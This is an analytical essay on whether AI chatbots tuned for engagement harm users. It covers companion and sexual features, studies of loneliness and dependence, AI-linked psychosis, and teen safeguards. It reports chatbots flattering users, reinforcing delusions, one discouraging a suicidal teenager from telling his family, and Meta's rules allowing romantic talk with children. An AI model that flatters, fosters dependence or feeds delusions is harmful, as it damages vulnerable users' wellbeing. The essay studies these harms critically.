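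It is unclear whether sexual features keep the people they attract. Grok's traffic fell, but xAI was restricting image creation during the same months, its rivals were improving, and many of January's new users had probably come because Grok was in the news. If sexual requests made up more than half of traffic in June, after the fall, the people who came for them may even have been the most loyal. Separate retention figures for companion users, image makers and everyone else would settle the question, but xAI hasn't published any.

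### Replika's removal of erotic role play

Replika made the opposite change, taking sexual features away from people who already had them. By early 2023 its maker, Luka, was charging about $70 a year for a version in which the character could be a romantic partner, and erotic role play was part of the appeal. That February, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, users in many countries found that their characters had begun to deflect sexual advances.

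Many users were distressed, and some described the change to Reuters as a rejection by someone they loved. Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka let only users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

The episode gives some support to both sides. Users clearly valued what they had lost, and a regulator who considers only the harm of sexual features would miss the harm of removing them suddenly. But the users' grief shows how tightly Replika had tied sex to attachment. They felt that a particular partner had turned cold, and a partner is harder to replace than an erotic story. The distinction between content and behaviour is much harder to apply when the sexual content comes from a character the user loves.

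### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI announced sexual content but never released it. In August 2025 Sam Altman said the company had resisted products that would "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of its mission, and gave the example of not putting a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced erotica for verified adults, to begin in December (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). The announcement came in the same month as the "Code Orange" memo, which makes a growth motive plausible. However, Altman defended the plan as a matter of adult freedom, and text erotica is different from the avatar he had ruled out.

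OpenAI postponed the feature to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely that March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes several objections. Advisers feared that explicit chats would foster unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the work served OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material sometimes produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.

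The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If 100 of every 1,000 users were under 18 and the error rate were the same for both age groups, the system would let in 10 children and lock out 90 adults until they proved their age. A stricter system would let in fewer children but lock out more adults.

Investors questioned why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate they would earn roughly $600 million a year, less than 2% of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to earn in 2026. This estimate leaves out websites and many sexual products, but OpenAI could hardly have captured the whole market. Zilan Qian, who studies dating chatbots at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, had predicted that erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money".

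The critics' first premise is that the market rewards companies for higher use. Here investors pushed the other way, because they cared more about business customers and the company's reputation than about extra hours of chat. The trade-off may be different for a company that is behind. xAI had fewer business customers to lose and a greater need for attention, so competition could push weaker firms to add sexual features even if the leaders avoid them.

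Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But shelving erotica did not remove romance from ChatGPT. One student in Chen and Hiniker's study was in a relationship with it.

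### Meta's rules on romantic chat

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards for chatbots had allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe sexual acts to a child during role play. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the examples allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them, and called them mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

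The document permitted romantic talk but didn't instruct the chatbots to flirt, and it doesn't show by itself that Meta wanted romance to raise children's use. But Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety limits made the chatbots boring. Meta was also selecting new versions of its characters by how often and how much people used them. If users responded well to romance, that process could favour it wherever the rules allowed it.

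In January 2026, New Mexico, which was suing Meta over child safety, filed internal company messages in court in which safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. The state alleged that Zuckerberg had resisted tighter limits. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

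### How far adult choice goes

Altman defended adult mode by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to film ratings, which keep children out of some films without banning those films for everyone. The comparison is persuasive for a private conversation between an adult and an invented character. Adults can already buy erotic novels, and it would be odd to forbid them a story because a machine wrote it. Some users also come to romance gradually. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi, told O'Brien that a friendship with a chatbot can turn romantic if the user steers it that way, depending on what is missing from that person's life.

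The objection about dependence applies mainly to how a chatbot behaves. Qian worries about what happens to human relationships when a flattering chatbot is available for sex at any hour. A defender can reply that a chatbot could offer explicit stories without using streaks, jealousy or notifications to keep people from leaving. That reply is sound but incomplete, because the experience of Replika's users suggests that people may become attached to a sexual character even without these tactics. Respect for adult choice would also require telling people about any such tactics, since an adult who chose Ani for the flirting could not have agreed to the character's instructions without seeing them.

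Film ratings also work only if someone checks viewers' ages. Common Sense Media found that Grok's website did not ask for users' ages and that its app accepted any birth date they entered. Even the one companion meant for teenagers eventually produced sexual content in long conversations. These faults come from how xAI applied the limits, and a company with better age checks could avoid some of them. But OpenAI, which has far more resources for safety, was not satisfied with its own system after months of work.

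Adult users' consent doesn't justify making sexual pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them, because the harm falls on the people depicted, who may never have used the product. Musk drew roughly this line when he said that Grok's adult settings permit some nudity of "imaginary adult humans". Enforcing that limit can reduce engagement. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, had deliberately allowed mature content since its launch. In 2025, under pressure from card processors and a new American law, it blocked sexual and other deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped.

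## What studies show about harm and its cause

Apart from the scandal over Grok's images, most of the argument about engagement concerns harm to users themselves. It depends on the critics' last two premises, which are that some of the features that raise usage harm people and that optimisation is the cause. Researchers have run trials of up to six weeks and followed some users for about a year. They have learned a good deal about attachment, less about wellbeing and very little about optimisation.

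### Heavy use, reliance, addiction and harm

A heavy chatbot user, such as a woman who writes stories with one for three hours a day, may simply enjoy it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on video games in which intense players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for emotional support so much that the chatbot displaces other people or becomes hard to stop using. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a similar definition, covering signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening but still sees his friends would not meet this definition, though he would if he stopped answering their calls.

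Addiction is more severe. In the worst cases, as Kirk and colleagues describe them, people pursue an activity even though it is damaging their health or livelihood. Fang and colleagues use two questionnaires to measure something close to addiction. One covers emotional dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot, and the other covers "problematic use", which is compulsive and has bad consequences. A high score on either is a warning sign but is not enough to diagnose addiction.

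Harm means being worse off than you would have been without the product. It can occur without any of the other three. For example, someone in the early stages of mania could ask a chatbot one question, get a reckless answer and act on it. Reliance can also be harmless, or the best option for someone with nobody else to talk to. Most studies measure use or reliance, so they give only indirect evidence of harm.

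### Relief from loneliness

Many users say that chatbots help them, and experiments have found that talking to one can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to different ways of spending 15 minutes and measured their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
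|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a human stranger did. The change after watching YouTube could have been due to chance. The groups were small, partly because about half of the recruits failed a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when the researchers included those people.

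In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered questions about loneliness. People were about six points less lonely after each conversation than before it, but the gap between the two groups did not widen during the week, so the relief didn't build up. The conversations made people feel better even though the chatbot had what a critic could call an engagement feature. It wrote to people who had been silent for two minutes, for example to ask whether they were still there.

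In a longer trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers had 296 first-term students text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved mood more than journaling did but had no more effect on loneliness.

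The two sets of results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a conversation, while the Canadian researchers compared loneliness before the trial with loneliness on day 15. The human pairs also had an advantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that they had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

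After the Canadian trial ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. This partly supports the companies' argument that people return to what helps them. The researchers stress that the chatbot did no harm and that it might help people who are more isolated than students are.

A chatbot designed for wellbeing may do better. The same review describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not get it.

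For some users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no support. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who used general assistants for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Some had stopped therapy because of the cost, and one could not afford $200 a session. Others did not want to burden their friends. They valued the chatbot because it was always available and didn't judge them, and several found it helped them put their feelings into words. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many kept using the chatbot despite these worries.

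Reviews show a similar pattern, though people who gave up on an app may never have reviewed it. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly one in five App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, and that 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the rest.

### What month-long trials found

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people became slightly less lonely but saw a little less of other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

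The heaviest users ended the month lonelier than the others, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but they didn't assign how much anyone used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. If a man's relationship ends in the second week, he may talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier on day 28. Adjusting for his loneliness on day 1 will not remove that connection.

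The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and the mean was just over five minutes. Character.AI's users averaged more than an hour and a half a day in 2024. The trial therefore included few, if any, of the people critics worry about most.

The engaging voice is a better test of whether a feature that raises usage also raises reliance, because people were randomly assigned to it. People with that voice spent 42% longer with the chatbot than people who typed (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4). Yet for a given amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent. That counts against the idea that whatever raises engagement must also raise reliance. But the voice affected how long people used the chatbot, so adjusting for usage time partly undoes the random assignment. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who talked longest.

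Kirk and colleagues' trial came closer to testing what critics have in mind, by randomly varying how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. The warm versions left people sadder at parting from the chatbot and keener on AI companionship, but neither better nor worse off. The average difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

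The result makes it unlikely that five to ten minutes a day with a warm chatbot does the average adult much harm within a month, but it does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If 2% of participants had got worse by half a standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect. The trial also fixed how long people talked, so nobody's use could grow to hours a day.

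People's attachment to the chatbot peaked at moderate warmth, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version. The warmest version put some people off. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. A company that adjusted warmth to hold people's attention would therefore probably settle on a moderately warm chatbot that most users found pleasant, which would be harder to recognise as a problem than a gushing one.

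Talking about personal matters added to the effect. Compared with a cold chatbot that discussed politics, a warm one that discussed personal matters led about one extra person in 11 to come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth alone had this effect on one extra person in 23. Companion apps normally combine warmth with personal conversation.

The researchers also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, people who had talked about personal matters every weekday had about the same emotional health as people who had one conversation, while people who had talked about politics were doing slightly better. Daily personal conversations may therefore have prevented a small improvement without making people's emotional health worse. However, people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

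### Following users for a year

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials do and include people who already use companion apps heavily. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

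Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start and use at the end. It did predict heavy use a year later, and people who were still using the app heavily by then had lower wellbeing. The researchers think that the app displaces time with other people. Their estimates of the two steps, in standard deviations, were:

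- People who used the app one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 less time with others in person.
- People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.15 higher.

Multiplying the two gives a tiny drop in wellbeing, about 0.02 standard deviations, through lost human contact. There may also have been a direct effect of about 0.06, but this could have been chance. Some users might be affected more than the average, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

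The order of events is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing and current use, so their figures would look the same if people had lost touch with their friends first and then turned to Character.AI. The people who returned for the second survey had also started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they didn't measure.

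In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults from four countries to see whether chatbot use came before loneliness or followed it. They surveyed each person four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected.

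The effect of loneliness on chatbot use therefore appeared with the more reliable measure, while the effect critics fear, that chatbot use increases loneliness, appeared only with the cruder one. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Dunn still thinks both effects are real, as she explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. If so, a lonely person could get caught in a loop of more chatbot use and more loneliness.

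### How chatbots reply to people in distress

Audits examine what chatbots write to vulnerable people, but not what happens to those people afterwards. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted about 47,000 messages from real conversations by how vulnerable the user seemed and what kind of reply the chatbot gave. When users were distressed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to reply with advice, while Replika tended to reply with questions and expressions of care. Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users write the characters.

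Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed people fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When their distress was about something internal, such as low self-worth, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. Chu and colleagues regard both questions and challenges as useful friction that can stop a conversation from reinforcing someone's mood. Critics of engagement optimisation tend to see follow-up questions as a way to keep people chatting. A question can help someone think or only prolong the chat, so the number of questions is a poor measure of harm.

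The comparison between products is weak because GPT-4.1's users were taking part in a controlled study, while the Replika and Character.AI chats came from fewer than 50 users of each product, who chose which chats to donate. The model that sorted the messages also missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back or referred someone elsewhere.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that companies can change such replies quickly. An October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the August version. In conversations about emotional reliance, the rate rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the test cases, and clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they assessed. A psychiatrist whose Stanford lab helped test GPT-5 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries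 that it gave much better advice than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### Crises and medical records

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies.

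Cases like these show that a chatbot can feed a delusion, but not how often this happens. Reporters hear about people whose families or lawyers come forward, so the true number could be far higher than 50. Studies of chat logs have a similar limit when they start with people who are already delusional. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced such users' beliefs. But the analysis can't show how many people with the same beliefs received a sensible reply and let the matter drop.

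Doctors have reported at least one case of mania in a ChatGPT user with no personal or family history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported the idea, and he wrote to several politicians before going into hospital. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

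Østergaard concludes that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The timing is consistent with this, but mania often begins in early adulthood and makes people talk more and sleep less. A single case can't show whether the intense chatbot use was an early symptom, a cause, or both.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there searched the medical records after they noticed more patients with delusions involving AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Jason Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, gives the main results of their study, which appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026:

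| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received mental-health care, December 2022 to April 2026 | 215,712 |
| Had a psychosis diagnosis and relevant mentions of AI in their records | 73 |
| Chatbot use judged to have made psychotic symptoms worse | 28 |
| Of the 28: chatbot amplified distorted beliefs they already had | 18 |
| Of the 28: chatbot triggered symptoms in someone who had none | 3 |

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the study. The true share is probably higher, because a chatbot appears in the records only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down. The total also includes people with all kinds of mental-health problems, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

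Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 psychosis patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. People may be more open to a chatbot's encouragement before they have learned to distrust a new delusion. But doctors may also ask more questions during a first episode, which would make them more likely to hear about the chatbot. The researchers had no group of similar patients without access to chatbots, so the figures depend on their judgement of what made each person worse.

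### What OpenAI's percentages can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of serious problems.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

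The groups overlap, so they should not be added together. They are based on signs in people's messages, not on diagnoses. OpenAI warns that catching most cases of a rare problem requires accepting some false alarms.

False alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, shows signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system correctly flags 90% of them, or 72,000. If it also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users, that adds about 480,000. The flagged group would then be about 0.07% of all users, but only 13% of those flagged would show real signs. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates, so the true figure could be well below 560,000, or higher if the system missed many cases.

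Even an accurate count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because some people become psychotic or manic every week without using a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT's users have these problems more often than expected, we would need the rate among similar people who don't use it, measured in the same way. The table shows how much the answer depends on that missing rate.

| Invented rate among similar non-users | Cases expected among 800 million | ChatGPT's 560,000 would be |
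|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 240,000 | 320,000 more than expected |
| 0.07% | 560,000 | As expected |
| 0.10% | 800,000 | 240,000 fewer than expected |

Even the first row would not establish the cause, since someone kept awake by mania may open ChatGPT at three in the morning, when nobody else is awake.

A weekly figure also gives little information about how many people are affected over a year. The annual total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 29 million if different people did so each week.

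ChatGPT is necessarily part of the cause of any attachment to it, but we don't know whether the 1.2 million people in the attachment estimate are worse off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the estimate as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, an unhealthy dependence. That concern is reasonable, but OpenAI reported only signs of "potentially heightened" attachment and did not report how those people were sleeping, working or getting on with their friends.

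OpenAI's percentages are still useful for planning. Even if only a tenth of the people flagged for possible psychosis or mania are really in trouble, 56,000 people who may need careful replies use ChatGPT every week.

### Adolescents

Most of this research covers only adults. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults, as did Zhang and colleagues, and the average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was 40. The university students in the Canadian trial were probably the youngest group in any of the experiments.

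Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used an AI companion for emotional or mental-health support. So most teenage users seem to want something else, such as entertainment, but a large number confide in a chatbot.

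There are good reasons to expect adolescents to be more vulnerable than adults. They are still learning how friendships work, so losing time with friends may harm them more than it would harm a 40-year-old. They may also find it harder to recognise flattery or bad advice. But we can't simply apply the adult results to adolescents. Among adults in Kirk and colleagues' study, the odds of having sought companionship from AI were about 50% higher for someone 20 years younger. Fang and colleagues, however, found slightly more emotional dependence among older participants.

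The direct evidence on teenagers is mostly individual cases and audits. One audit, cited by JCOTS, found that companion chatbots handled most mental-health emergencies badly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. A case like this can show that a safeguard failed, but not how common such failures are or whether optimisation caused them.

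A trial that gave teenagers a chatbot designed to hold their attention would be hard to justify. But researchers could randomly assign some existing users to a version with fewer notifications and less emotional pressure, and leave the others with the current version. They could also study the effects of Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to its characters in January 2026. If Meta shared its data, researchers could compare heavy and light users before and after the suspension to see whether losing the characters made the heavy users feel better or worse.

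### Other possible causes

Critics blame optimisation for the harm, but there are at least four other candidates.

Loneliness probably explains part of the connection between heavy use and low wellbeing. De Freitas and colleagues found that Cleverbot conversations in which people expressed loneliness averaged 34 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for others. Lonely people would therefore appear among the heaviest users even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Lonely conversations also made up about 5% of the total but contained about 10% of the messages, which gives critics an argument, because a company that trains on messages will learn disproportionately from lonely people.

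Vecchione and colleagues write that people turn to chatbots when care is expensive or unavailable, and argue that these gaps in care influence reliance on chatbots as much as design does. If therapy became cheaper, some people might rely less on ChatGPT even if OpenAI changed nothing.

Earlier illness helps explain who has a crisis. In the Vanderbilt records, patients whose existing beliefs a chatbot amplified outnumbered those in whom it triggered new symptoms by six to one. But a chatbot can still harm someone who was already ill. Judging whether it did requires knowing how the same person would have fared with a chatbot that gently disagreed, and the Vanderbilt records don't show this.

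Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training text, with its many love stories, could explain some clinging and flattery, but it doesn't easily explain this increase, because the body of existing love stories didn't change much in that time. Companies' later training is a more likely cause. Kirk and colleagues suspect training on what people prefer in single conversations. Such training optimises for approval, and a company could do it without looking at retention.

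**Users' own demand** is the explanation companies tend to prefer. People often choose the flattering or affectionate chatbot, as they did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. This explanation is compatible with optimisation, because optimisation is how a company finds out what people will choose and gives them more of it. The product can also create part of the demand. After a month with a warm chatbot, people's interest in future AI companionship was about six points higher on a 100-point scale than after a month with a cold one, while a single conversation made no clear difference.

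These explanations probably account for much of the difference in who gets hurt. None of them rules out an effect of design, and several could combine with it. A lonely person who starts using a chatbot for her own reasons may still fare worse if the company has trained it to keep her talking. The table shows how far the evidence supports each step in the critics' argument.

| Step | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
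|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies or models by usage makes people use a chatbot more | Chai's and Meta's A/B tests | Experiment |
| A warmer chatbot makes people more attached | Kirk and colleagues | Experiment |
| A flattering chatbot makes people less satisfied with their social lives | Ibrahim and colleagues | Experiment, but an exploratory result |
| Training on approval leads a chatbot to exploit vulnerable users | Williams and colleagues | Experiment with simulated users |
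| Heavier use makes people lonelier or less well | Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Association |
| Chatbots displace time with other people | Zhang and colleagues | Association |
| Chatbots make psychosis worse | The Vanderbilt records | Clinical judgement, with no comparison group |
| Optimising for engagement leaves users worse off | None | Untested |

Taken together, the experiments do not show that optimisation harms people, because each used a different chatbot and measured a different outcome. Chai raised retention in its tests but did not measure wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing, but they set the chatbot's warmth by hand instead of training the chatbot on usage.

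### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare two versions of the same model. Researchers would train one to increase replies and return visits, much as Chai did, and give the other the same amount of training for accuracy and helpfulness alone. They would then randomly assign people to a version without telling them which they had. A third group, given neither version, would show whether either was better than having no chatbot.

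Participants would have to be free to use the chatbot as much as they liked, because heavy use is one way harm might occur. The researchers would follow them for at least six months and measure loneliness, sleep, time with other people and whether they had tried and failed to cut down. The researchers should also recruit enough lonely people and existing companion users to report those groups' results separately.

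The size of the trial would depend on the harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average wellbeing, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. Rare crises would require many more. If 0.07% of one group and 0.14% of the other developed signs of psychosis or mania, the trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

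A large chatbot company could easily study whether engagement tuning harms users by keeping some of the groups in its A/B tests on the same model for six months, with users' consent, and asking them how they were doing. Few universities could afford such a study. Using an engagement-tuned model would also raise fewer ethical objections at the company than in a university laboratory if customers were already using that model.

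OpenAI could look for evidence of harm without running a new trial. In April 2025 it randomly assigned users to different versions of GPT-4o, including the flattering version that it later withdrew. If it still has the conversations, it could run its distress-detection system on those from each group and check whether the flattering version led to more signs of delusion or attachment. The test was probably too short to reveal slow changes in wellbeing, but because the assignment was random, any difference would be much better evidence of cause than the 0.07% figure.

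## How companies, app stores, courts and lawmakers can change the incentive

Nobody has directly tested whether training a chatbot for engagement leaves its users worse off, but companies, courts and legislatures are already acting. JCOTS recommends that Virginia legislate even though the science is still developing. It cites the history of social media, where companies' voluntary promises mostly failed and researchers lacked the data to determine whether the platforms caused harm. Most safeguards in place so far restrict particular features rather than change what a company gains by holding people's attention.

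### What companies could count instead

A company that stops judging its chatbot by time spent or return visits needs another measure, and each of the obvious ones has a weakness.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people a week later whether the advice helped | Flattery that they came to regret | People who still believe bad advice will rate it highly |
| Compare how long people meant to stay with how long they stayed | Use that exceeds their own intentions | Some will give the answer that sounds respectable |
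| Pause access for randomly chosen volunteers | Whether the product improves their lives | It is slow, and some will switch to a rival |
| Track the hours of the heaviest 1% of users | Growth that depends on a few people | Heavy use is not harm in itself |

Any of these would probably go wrong as the sole target, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early when it was rewarded for heart reactions. They would be safer as grounds for blocking a release. A company could keep using retention to find out which products people want, but refuse to release a version that raised retention while more users regretted the time they spent. Investors would also have to care about the new measures, since a company that publishes only its number of daily users will be judged on that number.

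### Breaks, limits and a ban for minors

Break reminders are popular with companies and lawmakers, partly because they cost little. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). A teenager who chats for an hour before school, an hour after school and an hour at bedtime would never see the reminder. Teenagers and parents can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Quiet Hours should do more than reminders, because they end the conversation instead of suggesting a break.

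Less than two weeks before that launch, OpenAI removed a limit that had sometimes made free users wait before continuing a long text chat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The limit must often have interrupted useful work, and OpenAI presumably imposed it to save on computing. But free users also see most of the ads, so OpenAI now has more room to show ads and one fewer limit on heavy use.

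Character.AI gave up far more in 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It announced the ban in October, the same month California's governor signed the state's companion law and a year after Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother, sued the company. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, although the company could also have been worried about its reputation. Google took a narrower approach. Its chatbot, according to JCOTS, has built-in rules for minors that stop it from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion.

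A company can easily change these limits, and outsiders can seldom check how well they work. The limits also barely affect the company's incentives with adults, who supply most of its revenue.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sets out rules that go well beyond blocking sexual role-play. With users under 18, ChatGPT is supposed to avoid romantic talk, discourage emotional dependence on it and never suggest that it has feelings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called the launch an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. The rules show that OpenAI thinks it can train a chatbot to follow them, but not that the behaviour they restrict harms adults. In a month-long trial, a warm chatbot left adults' average emotional health unchanged.

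It's less clear that the mode works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies.

| Protection | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No explicit sexual role-play | It held |
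| No friend-like behaviour | ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person |
| Referrals to help in a crisis | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that were warranted |
| Alerts to parents | None arrived for more than a dozen new accounts, even after explicit talk of suicide |
| Study Hours set by a parent | A teenager could leave study mode by deleting a prefix |
| Detecting teenagers who register as adults | Test accounts never switched over, even after the tester claimed to be 13 |

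Some protections did worse after the teen mode launched than before. But OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's underlying models on 6 August, around the end of the first round of tests, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline. The cause doesn't affect the rating, which concerns how the product performs now.

The last row of the table matters most for any rule that treats minors differently. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* points out that ChatGPT has no card check or app-store gate, so its first safeguard is guessing a user's age from behaviour. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets none of the protections for minors.

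### Release tests for emotional reliance

A release test can influence a company's decisions more than a reminder can, because a bad result can stop the launch. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether ChatGPT's replies encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI now runs a harder version, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and adapts to each reply. The score is the share of ChatGPT's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

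This score can make a model sound safer than it is. If 97% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, 60% of 30-reply conversations will contain at least one bad reply. OpenAI deliberately chooses difficult conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

Suppose that a chatbot with 100 million daily users has a new version ready. An A/B test shows that it raises daily users by 3%, but it fails the reliance test, for which the company had set a minimum of 96% in advance. (All the numbers are invented.)

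| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 million | 103 million |
| Acceptable replies in the reliance test | 97% | 94% |
| Test conversations of 30 replies with at least one bad reply | 60% | 84% |

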